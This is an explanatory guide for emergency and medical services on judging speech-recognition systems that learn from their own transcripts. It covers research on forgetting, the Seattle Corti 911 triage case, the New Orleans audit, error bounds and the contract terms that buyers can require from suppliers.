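A system can learn more from another model's transcripts than from its own if the other model is accurate enough. In Baltimore, where Whisper was almost as accurate as Qwen3-ASR, training Qwen3-ASR on Whisper's transcripts brought the WER down to 33.7%, a lower rate than training on its own transcripts gave. In Chicago, Whisper was much less accurate than Qwen3-ASR, and its transcripts helped less than Qwen3-ASR's own.

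Other experiments suggest that the quality of the first labels matters more than any general rule about filtering. *Confidence Score Guided Incremental and Speaker Adaptive Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) found that a confidence filter worked better on elderly people's speech than keeping every label or choosing labels at random. *StreamHear* (2026) found that discarding low-confidence labels never helped on companies' earnings calls, where its teacher had already adapted to that kind of speech. In *ReHear* (2026), repeated self-training often failed to improve on a model trained only on human transcripts, even with strict rules for rejecting bad labels, particularly for earnings calls and meetings. Results were better when a second model used the audio to correct the labels.

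### What Amazon's models gained and lost

Amazon has studied voice assistants that keep learning this way for months. In *ILASR*, Chennupati, Rao and colleagues (2022) trained recognisers on 180,000 hours of requests from the first half of 2021. A larger teacher model, itself trained partly on human transcripts, labelled the recordings. The system deleted each recording within about ten minutes to protect users' privacy.

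The word error rate (WER) fell by 24% relative to the starting model on requests with words and phrases that had become much more common in 2021. It rose by 2.6% on general requests from 2018 and 2019. When the researchers added older, human-transcribed recordings to the training data, the WER fell by 20% on the requests with newly common words and rose by 1.2% on the older requests.

After each round, the system also measured the WER on its evaluation set and went back to the previous model if it had risen. That rule catches a generally bad update, but not one that improves common requests and damages a small group of users, because the rule relies on a single average. Deleting the audio also means that investigators who later find a learned error can't listen to the recordings that caused it.

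In *Federated Self-Learning with Weak Supervision for Speech Recognition*, Rao, Chennupati and colleagues (2023) replaced the larger teacher because it wouldn't fit on a user's device. They used a teacher the same size as the student, and the teacher's parameters were a moving average of successive versions of the model. They trained on 4,500 hours of requests from 800,000 devices.

If the teacher never changed, the student made no progress on new uses. If the researchers updated the teacher at every step and gave the latest version much more weight, the training failed to settle on a working model. They suspected that errors were feeding back from student to teacher. With slower updates, the WER fell by 14.1% on new uses but rose by 13.6% on requests from 2020. Mixing in older recordings with human transcripts cut the loss on the 2020 requests to 5.9%, but also cut the gain on new uses to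 12.5%. Adding signals like those from users' reactions also reduced the losses, although the researchers simulated these signals.

### Why a model forgets

The losses on older requests are examples of forgetting, which can happen because a model uses the same parameters for all speech. If an emergency centre retrains its recogniser on calls from motorway telephones, the training procedure measures errors only on those calls. It keeps any parameter change that reduces those errors, even if the change makes the model worse at recognising children's speech. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

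The simplest remedy is replay, also called rehearsal, in which engineers mix recordings from earlier training with the new ones. A change that makes the system worse at recognizing earlier kinds of speech then raises the measured error. Replay works only for the kinds of speech found in the stored recordings, and emergency or medical services may have legal reasons not to keep recordings.

Another approach is to limit changes to the model's weights. Engineers may freeze part of the model, or estimate how much each weight matters for recognising earlier speech and penalise changes to the important ones. A stricter penalty protects more of the old ability but leaves less room to learn.

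Engineers can also average the old and new models. If $\theta_{t-1}$ is the old set of parameters and $\tilde{\theta}_t$ the set after training on new speech, the released model is

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta\,\tilde{\theta}_t$$

With $\eta = 1/t$, the second kind of speech gets a weight of 1/2 and the fifth gets 1/5. Averaging needs no stored recordings, but the model learns less from each later kind of speech.

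Finally, engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train small added parts. A common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large one. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the two narrow matrices may contain 40,000 numbers in total instead of a million. If the supplier keeps them separate, removing them restores the old model exactly. While active, they can change the model's output as much as full retraining would, so their small size doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

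### What experiments on forgetting have found

In a 2024 study, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme tested continual learning without human labels for the new speech. Their model first learned from audiobooks with human transcripts, then from its own transcripts of recordings with six combinations of accent and microphone. It processed each batch only once, with no indication of when the combination changed. The researchers kept two copies of the model. One learned quickly and produced the pseudo-labels, while the other, which they tested, was a slowly changing average.

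The average WER over all seven kinds of speech fell from 13.2% to 9.5%, close to the 9.1% that replay achieved with human transcripts. On the hardest combination, an Indian accent recorded with a poorly matched microphone, it fell from 31.7% to 19.1%. On audiobooks it still rose slightly, from 6.8% to 7.2%.

Without protection against forgetting, the model lost less of its old ability when trained on its own labels than on human ones. This is probably because its own labels mostly match what it already does, so training changes it less. For the same reason, self-training can fail to correct an error the model makes repeatedly.

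The same researchers published three papers in 2026 that used human transcripts throughout. In *Inverse-Hessian Regularization for Continual Learning in ASR*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) trained a model on American speakers, then on speakers from England, Australia, India and Scotland, in that order. The recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. After each stage, their method estimated which changes to the weights would do little harm to recognition of the previous accent and scaled the update accordingly. In a second experiment, they trained the model on audiobooks, then on four combinations of accent and microphone.

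Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) repeated both sequences with a different method in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*. They first let the model learn the new speech freely, then split the resulting change into many components. They used new recordings and a few stored old ones to set how much of each component to keep. One stored recording for each earlier accent was enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

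Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, taught a multilingual model Dutch from the Netherlands and then Dutch from Belgium, testing its English, German and Spanish as it learned. They trained only small parts of the model, confined the changes to its less influential directions, and averaged the result with the previous version. The table compares these methods with simpler ones. For the multilingual model, it shows results for German, the language whose recognition worsened most.

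| Order of training | Method | WER on earlier speech, before and after | WER on the last speech learned, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, English, Australian, Indian, Scottish | Plain retraining | American: 15.4% to 18.2% | Scottish: 13.5% to 10.5% |
| Same | Scaling the update to protect the previous accent | American: 15.4% to 15.0% | Scottish: 13.5% to 11.5% |
| Same | Selecting components, one stored recording per accent | American: 15.4% to 16.0% | Scottish: 13.5% to 11.0% |
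| Audiobooks, then four accent and microphone combinations | Plain retraining | Audiobooks: 6.4% to 17.0% | Last combination: 32.9% to 4.9% |
| Same | Replay with 200 stored recordings | Audiobooks: 6.4% to 7.6% | Last combination: 32.9% to 5.4% |
| Same | Scaling the update to protect the previous speech | Audiobooks: 6.4% to 8.1% | Last combination: 32.9% to 6.2% |
| Multilingual model, then Dutch, then Belgian Dutch | LoRA, no protection | German: 11.3% to 88.4% | Belgian Dutch: 37.9% to 14.7% |
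| Same | Small parts, restricted changes and averaging | German: 11.3% to 14.4% | Belgian Dutch: 37.9% to 20.4% |

The average WER can fall even when an update makes the system much worse on some recordings. In the microphone experiment, plain retraining reduced the average WER from 17.1% to 12.4% but more than doubled the WER on audiobooks. A report that gave only the average would have shown a clear success.

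Further training can also erase a gain. In the accent experiment, plain retraining lowered the WER for Indian speakers from 21.4% to 16.0%. After the model then trained on Scottish speech, their WER rose to 22.2%, which was worse than before it had trained on Indian speech.

The protective methods also reduce accuracy on newly added speech. The multilingual model kept most of its accuracy on German, but its final WER on Belgian Dutch was 20.4%, compared with 13.6% for a separate model trained without protection against forgetting. When the last addition was strongly dialectal Flemish, the WERs were 59.2% and 29.7%, respectively. A service that can reliably identify which kind of speech is coming in may do better with separate models.

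WER can also fail to reveal that a model never learned a function. In *Learning to Hear Hesitation* (Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues, 2026), Whisper had to transcribe speech and mark fillers, repetitions, pauses and interruptions such as coughs. These marks can be clinically useful because hesitant speech may accompany dementia. The study used manually annotated speech, starting with recordings of Malaysian students who spoke English as a second language.

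Averaging the old and new models gave the lowest WER on the students' speech, 9.6% against 16.0% before training, and slightly lowered the WER on audiobooks. But the averaged model produced no markers. The WER did not reflect this failure because markers were removed from the text before it was calculated. With replay, the model learned the markers fairly well, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its WER was 12.5% on the students' speech and rose from 3.5% to 4.6% on audiobooks.

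The choice of method also mattered when the researchers took a version that did produce markers and trained it on speech from people with dementia, then on speech from people with mild cognitive impairment. Replay preserved the markers best and averaging preserved ordinary transcription best, so a hospital that needed both markers and transcription would have to test the system on each.

### What these experiments leave untested

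Most of these experiments present one accent, language or microphone at a time. Even the 2024 study, which did not signal to the model when the kind of speech changed, presented one kind after another. Calls to a dispatch centre vary in all three ways within the same hour, and they also contain road noise, interruptions and people shouting in the background.

The longest sequence also had only seven kinds of speech, whereas a system that updates monthly will change 60 times in five years. Small losses could accumulate, or later training could restore some of what earlier training removed. Amazon's experiments ran for months on real requests, but these were commands to a voice assistant, which are weak evidence of how well a recogniser would transcribe a frightened caller.

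The strongest results in 2026 relied on human transcripts. They show that the remedies can protect old abilities when the new labels are good, but not how well the remedies work when many labels are wrong. Replay could even preserve an error if the stored recordings have pseudo-labels instead of human transcripts.

None of these experiments measured whether a dispatcher sent help to the right place or whether a clinician noticed a wrong dose. They also didn't test what happens to a cardiac arrest classifier when the recogniser that feeds it keeps changing. A low WER after self-training is a reason to test an update in the service, but it can't replace that test.

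### What to check before a system learns from its own transcripts

The supplier should break down the training hours by who or what wrote the labels: people who listened to the audio, a separate model, the recogniser itself, or users whose corrections served as labels. It should also say how many hours of human transcripts came from your service, because human transcripts from another city may not help. When Chaparala and colleagues trained Whisper on human transcripts from Baltimore, its word error rate on Chicago police radio rose from 111% to 119%.

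You can judge the filter by the share of wrong transcripts it keeps and the share of correct ones it keeps. The supplier can measure both on a sample that people have transcribed, and should report addresses, drug names and call signs separately. You can also test the filter on a street name that the system often gets wrong. Searching the transcripts for "Mill Lane" won't find the calls in which the system wrote "Hill Lane", so you would need to find the calls by the address where crews eventually arrived. You can then listen to those calls and count how many wrong transcripts went into training.

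The next thing to check is which old recordings the supplier keeps for replay and who transcribed them. These recordings should include rare kinds of call that matter to the service, such as calls made during floods or by people struggling to breathe. A separate set of old recordings should stay out of training, because a model's results on recordings it has trained on don't show how well it still transcribes similar speech. If the law or the contract requires old recordings to be deleted, the supplier should name the method it uses instead to limit forgetting, and show results for it.

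Results should be reported separately for each accent, language, site and type of line, because an average can hide a decline in some groups, as it did in the microphone experiment. Some groups will have few calls, so the comparison will need statistical tests suited to small samples.

The supplier should compare each update with both the previous version and the version the service originally accepted. If the rules allow any group's word error rate to rise by up to 0.3 percentage points per update, twelve monthly updates could each pass and together raise it by 3.6 points.

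## Judging a supplier's claims when no results are published

The checks described so far depend on test results, which a supplier may never provide. It may instead offer a demonstration, a press release and a single percentage. The Seattle Fire Department has used software from Corti, a Danish company, since before the pandemic, and outsiders still can't tell how often the software's suggestions are right.

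### What happened in Seattle

Corti first listened to Seattle's 911 calls to test whether its software could detect symptoms of cardiac arrest. The data-sharing agreement it signed in 2019 described an application that "trains itself by listening to actual calls". According to the agreement, Corti was still developing this application, and access to 911 calls was critical to it. According to Beekman, the department at first used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

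Live prompts began in December 2023. The software now listens to every 911 medical call, and when a call seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, a prompt on the dispatcher's screen suggests a transfer. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. Dispatchers may ignore the prompt, and the department says it doesn't penalise those who do.

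A wrong transfer matters because an ambulance ordered by a nurse may take much longer to arrive. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department changed AMR's contract in 2022 to exempt these ambulances from the city's time standards and from tracking. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her, although she called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit her estate brought against the city and AMR. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026.

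In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026, after questions from *The Seattle Times*, a department spokesperson said the increase was 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. Officials also couldn't explain how they measured the technology's success or describe their current contracts with Corti, although the city was paying about $260,000 a year.

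One result does bear on the department's stated aim for the prompts, which was to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently. In a 2025 talk, Sayre said that this hadn't happened and that dispatchers still used the nurse line at different rates. He nevertheless described the system as validated and proposed using it next on more serious calls.

### The 2019 warning and the official replies

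In 2019, four years before the live prompts began, a city technology officer warned in a memo that AI could reproduce or worsen bias in life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these apparently led to almost no action. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the memo's concerns, and reports that experts want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

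The memo shows that the city knew in 2019 which results to ask for, though it doesn't show that the software treats any group unfairly. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee in September 2026 that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone. A stroke, a strong accent or a speech impairment can affect all three, so an overall accuracy figure wouldn't be enough to answer the memo.

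The department and Corti both stress that people remain in charge. Corti says trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols and its software supports their judgment. The department calls its approach conservative. Corti also says it doesn't own the Seattle data and isn't allowed to use it to train models for other customers.

Human control is a safeguard, since a dispatcher who hears that a caller is struggling to breathe can reject a bad suggestion. But the prompts are meant to influence dispatchers. If they caused the increase in transfers, as claimed in the 2024 release, they changed some decisions, and someone needs to check whether those changes were right.

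Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they didn't immediately give details. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI tools, says no results or timetable had appeared by the time of the memo story. It also says the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

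The evaluators may have useful data. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026), a city bulletin, describes software that links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes. The city developed it with the department and the university's medical school. But Scoggins said that tracking waits for nurse-ordered ambulances was up to AMR. Without AMR's records, an evaluation could miss the delays that make a wrong transfer dangerous.

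### Does the Seattle system learn by itself?

Beekman reports that Corti has used residents' calls to train its AI for the department. The reporting doesn't show how often the live model changes, or whether it has changed at all since December 2023. The phrase in the 2019 agreement doesn't show this either, so there isn't enough evidence to call the live system self-learning.

A dated list of releases would mostly settle whether learning caused an increase in transfers. It should identify the versions of the recogniser, the model that judges calls and the threshold for showing a message, because a new threshold alone could increase transfers.

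The city has published more about another Corti product, but those statements don't apply to the 911 prompts. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers Corti Assistant, which transcribes ambulance crews' conversations with patients in a pilot planned to last at least six months from August 2026. The assessment states that Corti doesn't train on data entered into the app, but that Corti and the department will analyse pilot data together, partly to improve the app. That analysis could lead to new settings or new instructions to a language model, so the app could be updated even if Corti never trains on the data.

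Reading an assessment like this means checking the answers against the questions and each other. Asked for metrics, the department named none. Asked for any data or research on the expected benefits, it wrote that hospitals and doctors' offices have used the software for many years. Crews are to tell patients that none of their information will be stored outside their official medical record, but according to another answer, Corti's cloud stores and processes the data before it is deleted.

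The pilot could still produce good evidence. Crews will keep taking their own notes, which the department treats as the authoritative record, so the department could count how often the software changes a dose or omits an allergy. Reviewers would need access to the spoken words for at least some cases, because a busy paramedic's notes may omit details too.

### What some press accounts get wrong

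Some accounts of the Seattle case go further than the evidence. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the use of Corti's AI contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. Hogan died in 2022, before the live prompts were introduced, so they can't have caused her transfer. Her case is evidence about the nurse line and the lack of time standards, which still affect callers the software now suggests transferring.

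According to the same entry, the system routed callers to the nurse line, but dispatchers route the calls and the software only suggests the transfer. This affects what an evaluation should measure, because a dispatcher may reject a wrong prompt, accept it, or make a wrong transfer without a prompt.

The 32% increase is also compatible with dispatchers rejecting most of the prompts. Suppose transfers rise from 1,000 to 1,320 and the software shows 4,000 prompts. If dispatchers would have transferred 900 of those callers anyway and transfer another 320 because of the prompts, they have acted in line with 1,220 prompts, or about 31%, and rejected the rest. To know how often dispatchers follow prompts, you need the number of prompts and what happened after each one.

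Corti's work in Seattle wasn't entirely hidden, although the headline of The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* says nobody was told about the system. Callers weren't told, and the live prompts had no public review, but Corti had promoted the work for years, and The Urbanist's account of the city's AI pilots mentions a test of Corti's audio analysis on non-emergency calls. Corti's chief executive wrote that AI had given real-time support in cities like Seattle since 2019. The department says that live use began only in 2023 and only for the nurse line. A buyer who had relied on the chief executive's statement would have credited the product with about four extra years of live experience.

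The city has publicly reviewed some of the same department's other technology. Garcia and Jones (2022) examined its computer-aided dispatch software for the City Auditor in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. Duan (2026) reports in *Seattle Fire Department wants to start using drones* that the department also submitted its plan for up to three drones to public comment. Reviews under the city's surveillance ordinance concern how technology observes people and how that could affect their rights. The public would have learned about Corti from such a review, but the review wouldn't necessarily have measured how often the system's prompts were right.

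### Why more transfers do not mean more correct transfers

The 32% increase in transfers could be good or bad, depending on whether the extra callers needed advice or an ambulance. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways transfers could rise by 32% in a city with 10,000 medical calls a year, of which 1,000 are suitable for a nurse line.

| | Before the prompts | After, if the prompts are good | After, if the prompts are poor |
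|---|---|---|---|
| Calls transferred | 600 | 792 | 792 |
| Suitable for the nurse line | 540 | 750 | 580 |
| Needed an ambulance | 60 | 42 | 212 |
| Share of transfers that were correct | 90% | 95% | 73% |
| Share of suitable calls transferred | 54% | 75% | 58% |

Wrong transfers fall by 30% if the prompts are good and rise to three and a half times the earlier number if they are poor, but a supplier could report the same 32% increase in transfers in a press release either way. Transfers could also rise for other reasons, such as a busy flu season, new staff or a change in the department's rules, so even the claim that the prompts caused the increase needs a comparison to support it.

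To tell the two cases apart, someone has to decide which transfers were correct. Clinicians who don't work for the supplier could listen to a random sample of transferred calls without seeing whether the software had shown a prompt. They should judge each call on what the dispatcher could have known at the time. A separate check should cover what happened to the patients, including repeat calls to 911, ambulance waits and hospital admissions. Neither check can replace the other, because a patient may get worse after a reasonable transfer or recover by luck after being wrongly sent to a nurse.

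The sample should also include calls that dispatchers didn't transfer, so that reviewers can find suitable callers whom the software missed. It should include calls in which dispatchers rejected the software's prompts, so that reviewers can check whether dispatchers are correcting the software's mistakes or ignoring good advice.

Workload figures have the same weakness. KIRO 7 reports that Ava, a virtual assistant for Snohomish County's non-emergency line, has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. That figure measures how much people use Ava, not how many received the right answer. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an assistant nicknamed Lezle cut dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56% over 30 days, but sending callers away by mistake also reduces dispatchers' workload. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that early on, Lezle told some people who had been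 in crashes to file a report online, when dispatchers would have sent an officer.

### An audit without errors in New Orleans

New Orleans uses its software for a much narrower task, which makes claims about it easier to check. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), city officials confirmed in August 2026 that an AI voice agent had answered one category of 911 calls since 2023 without callers being told. The agent, made by the emergency-call software company Carbyne, screens repeat calls about crashes under narrow conditions. Officials reported that a full audit found no errors, but they didn't define what counted as a call being "processed properly".

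Software with a narrow task can fail in fewer ways, and reviewers can more easily agree on the right answer. If there are few enough calls, a centre can check all of them instead of a sample. The Seattle software handles calls about every kind of medical complaint, and two clinicians might disagree about whether a patient with mild chest pain should have gone to a nurse line.

Still, the missing definition could hide the error that matters most. For example, a bridge crash might bring in 40 calls before a 41st caller reports a second crash nearby. The agent asks whether the call is about the known crash. The caller can see only one wreck, assumes the agent means that one, and says yes, so the agent ends the call. This call was "processed properly" if that means the agent followed its script, but not if it means that every new emergency reached a dispatcher.

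An audit report for such a system should therefore state how many callers had something new to report and how many of them reached a person. It should also explain how the auditors got these numbers. A transcript alone may not reveal the second crash, so they would need to compare the time and place of each screened call with later incidents.

### How much a clean record proves

Even with a good definition, the meaning of "no errors" depends on how many cases someone checked. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result:

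$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases.

| Independent cases, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors that rate would cause in 100,000 calls |
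|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

For scale, the Seattle Fire Department counted 197,926 emergency calls of all kinds in 2025, according to Duan. The bound shows how bad the system could still be, given the evidence so far. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent. Forty calls about one bridge crash share a location, road noise and probably a cell tower, so they provide less evidence than forty calls about different crashes. For the same reason, 300 sentences from ten emergency calls don't count as 300 cases. If a supplier counts sentences or words, a buyer should ask how many separate calls those came from.

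The bound also depends on how many errors the reviewers notice. If they would catch only half, finding no errors in 300 cases puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If they catch a share *s* of errors, the bound for *n* cases is 3/(*ns*). You can estimate *s* by adding calls with known errors to the review and measuring the share that the reviewers find.

If the auditors checked every past call and would have recognised every error, there is no sampling uncertainty about those calls. The rule of three still applies to future calls, but only if they resemble the old ones and the software stays the same. After an update, the earlier clean record comes from a version that the service no longer uses.

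If the review finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/*n*. One critical error in 300 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. A supplier that has since fixed the fault still can't exclude that error, because the fix is itself an update and the new version needs its own test.

### When an accuracy figure leads to enforcement

Very low advertised error rates deserve particular attention because supporting them can take an enormous number of test cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a rate of severe hallucinations (serious invented statements) below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe hallucinations.

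The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024, after his office's investigation concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the figures were true. When Pieces uses such measures in advertising, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

A buyer can ask for the same explanation before any regulator becomes involved. The definition of "severe" alone could change the result by a large factor. One reviewer might count a wrong drug name as severe only if it harmed the patient, while another might count it whenever a doctor could have acted on it. A supplier that catches most errors before delivery might also publish the rate after its checks, which would be misleading unless every customer gets those checks.

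### Ranking the evidence

Most claims combine several kinds of evidence, and it helps to separate them. In a promotional video for Corti, Seattle's lead dispatcher described the partnership as a daily effort to save more lives. He may be right, but he wasn't reporting a measurement. Critics' opinions should also be kept separate from measurements. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, says that automatic transcription in emergency services has long been Bender's nightmare example. Her concern is a reason to test the system, but a test might not confirm it.

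Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) is more useful. It reports that Google's tool for Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire alert service, reduced the word error rate on degraded fire radio from 38% to 22.34%, and that volunteers' satisfaction with the transcription tools rose from 35.3% to 92.3%. The error figures have a defined measure, a baseline and a named type of audio. But more than one word in five is still wrong, and the announcement doesn't say how many recordings Google tested, who transcribed them, or how often the tool got a location wrong.

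The table ranks common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial or demonstration | A dispatcher's praise in a promotional video | Someone who knows the product likes it |
| Volume or workload | 220,000 calls handled; 32% more transfers | People use the product, or behaviour changed after it arrived |
| Supplier's summary of its own test | A lower word error rate on fire radio | The supplier measured something relevant, but outsiders can't check how |
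| Published study of another version, task or site | Danish research on Corti's detection of cardiac arrest | The approach can work under the conditions studied |
| The service's own audit, with definitions and counts | A New Orleans audit that defined a correct result | How well the software handled those calls |
| Independent test of the exact version on the service's own calls | A University of Washington evaluation, if it identifies the version and measures errors | How well this version is likely to perform here |

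The order is a guide, and the quality of each study matters too. A supplier's careful test on 5,000 calls may be more informative than a consultant's test on 20. The Copenhagen randomised trial is stronger evidence about cardiac-arrest alerts than any audit in the table, but Seattle can't use it to judge whether prompts about a nurse line are correct.

An independent evaluator should choose the test cases, keep them from the supplier until the test is over, and be free to report a bad result. A consultant chosen and paid by the supplier, and given recordings the supplier selected, can follow every instruction and still produce a flattering result. In Seattle, the university is separate from Corti but already works with the fire department on data, so its report should state who set the questions and who could see the findings before publication.

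Missing evidence shouldn't count as neutral. A policy from UW Medicine (2025), the University of Washington's health system, lists criteria for AI systems, one of which covers systems whose error rate is higher than that of current practice or unknown. Grouping the two makes sense for a buyer, because errors harm patients whether or not anyone has measured the error rate.

### Why suppliers withhold results, and how they can publish them

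Suppliers can have good reasons for not publishing everything. Emergency calls contain names, addresses and medical details, and a voice can identify someone even after the name is removed. In Seattle's assessment of the ambulance pilot, the city's fire department says patient care records aren't open to public disclosure requests. A supplier also can't release recordings that belong to its customers.

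Suppliers may also withhold results to protect trade secrets, because a competitor could copy a choice of training data or a model design that may have taken years of work. Some may worry that publishing details of failures would help people who want to deceive the system. Others may worry that customers would compare error rates from different kinds of recordings, when a system with a 12% error rate on clear office calls can be worse than one with a 25% error rate on radio traffic from a fire.

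These arguments support protecting recordings, code and some technical details much more strongly than they support withholding a count of errors. Google could publish its Watch Duty figures without releasing any of the radio recordings, and adding the numbers of recordings and critical errors would have revealed little more about the model.

A supplier that wants to protect its data can publish results in several ways:

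- It can release totals, with the number of calls, the number of errors of each kind and the version tested. If a group is very small, it can combine it with a similar group or report a range, so that nobody can identify a caller.
- It can let the buyer run the test. The service keeps its recordings on its own computers, installs the exact version it would use, and sends the supplier only the results.
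- It can give an outside evaluator confidential access to the recordings and the system. The evaluator publishes the method and the findings, after checking that they contain no personal data or trade secrets.
- It can supplement real calls with acted ones, which it may share freely. Actors can cover rare emergencies, but they seldom sound like frightened callers on bad lines, so good results on acted calls can't replace a test on real ones.

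If a table combines small groups, such as speakers of six languages, to protect their privacy, the average may hide a very poor result for one group. The evaluator should still examine each group privately and tell the service about any serious problem. The public report can then name the problem without giving a count that might identify someone.

A supplier may refuse even these arrangements. The buyer then has to decide without knowing the error rate, and can limit the product to tasks where errors do little harm, such as searching old recordings for training examples. This limit reduces the supplier's revenue, which may encourage it to produce a test.

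### Evidence to require by contract

A buyer has the most influence before signing. In Seattle, for example, AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and Scoggins said that tracking nurse-ordered ambulances would now need the company's agreement. A contract for a speech system should include the following terms.

1. **A written version of every performance claim.** For each percentage, the supplier states what it counted, out of how many cases, over what period and with which version. A claim of "50% more transfers" would have to come with the number of transfers before and after, and with evidence that they were correct.
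2. **An independent test before live use.** The buyer chooses the evaluator and the calls, including calls that the supplier hasn't used in training. The contract sets the number of cases in advance. If the buyer needs to show that critical errors are below 0.1%, then 300 clean calls won't be enough.
3. **Results for the groups and errors that matter.** The supplier or evaluator reports critical errors separately, and gives results by accent, language, disability and type of line where the numbers allow it. Each result comes with its count, so that a reader can tell a reliable figure from one based on eight calls.
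4. **New evidence for each update and each new use.** Test results apply only to the version tested, and the right to refuse or reverse an update is worth little if the buyer has no results to base that decision on. A move from minor complaints to more serious calls also needs a new test, even if the software stays the same.
5. **A complete account of how the buyer's data can change the system.** The account covers training, word lists, thresholds and instructions. A statement that the supplier "does not train on customer data" is only part of it.
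6. **Outcome data from everyone who handles the call.** If another company takes transferred patients, its own contract must require it to record waits, repeat calls and outcomes, and to share them with the evaluator. The speech supplier can't provide data that only the ambulance contractor holds.
7. **Permission to publish.** The buyer and the evaluator may publish total results, including bad ones, after removing personal data and genuine trade secrets. The supplier must get the buyer's written approval before advertising results from its service, and must correct the advertisement if the figures turn out to be wrong.
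8. **A consequence for missing evidence.** Live use starts only after the supplier has delivered the agreed results. If it fails to deliver them later, the buyer may stop payments or suspend the affected function without paying a penalty.

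## Choosing the errors that matter and measuring a baseline

A contract can require a supplier to report critical errors, but the service has to decide which errors are critical. It also has to know how often they happen now, or it can't tell whether an update has reduced them. Both tasks start with the harm the service wants to prevent.

### From a harmful event to a rate

For each harm, the service should write down the event, the output error that could contribute to it, the person who might catch that error in time, and the rate to measure. The table does this for three harms, with two rates for each because staff catch some errors before they reach a patient.

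| Harmful event | Output error | Who might catch it | Rate for the system | Rate for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambulance goes to the wrong street | The transcript shows an address that the caller didn't give | The call-taker, who repeats the address to the caller | Calls with a wrong or missing address, out of calls in which the caller gave one | Ambulances sent to a wrong address, out of those same calls |
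| Resuscitation starts late because nobody recognises a cardiac arrest | No alert appears, or it appears too late to help | The dispatcher, who asks whether the patient is awake and breathing | Arrests without a timely alert, out of all confirmed arrests | Arrests that the dispatcher didn't recognise during the call, out of all confirmed arrests |
| A patient gets too much of a drug | The record shows a wrong drug, number or unit, or omits a dose already given | The paramedic who signs the record, or a nurse who questions it | Doses wrong or missing in the draft, out of all doses spoken | Doses still wrong or missing after the paramedic signs, out of all doses spoken |

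Each error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times that error could have happened. If callers gave an address in 400 calls and the system got ten of them wrong, the error rate is 2.5%. Dividing by all 100,000 transcribed words instead would give 0.01%.

The people in the third column can catch an error only if they have information other than the system's output. A call-taker who heard "fourteen" may notice "forty" on the screen. If she instead reads "forty Mill Lane" aloud from the screen, a frightened caller may say yes. A nurse who opens the record an hour later has no audio to compare it with. A service can test this safeguard by planting known errors in simulated calls and counting how many the staff catch.

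The service also makes errors without the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a research review, during the first emergency call dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital.

### Twenty words from one caller

Suppose a caller says these 20 words: "Um, my husband has collapsed, uh, we are at fourteen Mill Lane, um, please send help, he is not breathing."

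If the system changes "fourteen" to "forty" and gets the other 19 words right, its word error rate (WER) is 5%, and the ambulance may go to the wrong house. If it drops only "um", "uh" and "um", its WER is 15%, but nobody is harmed. Dropping only "not" also gives a WER of 5%, but a program that looks for cardiac arrests in the text would then classify the man as breathing.

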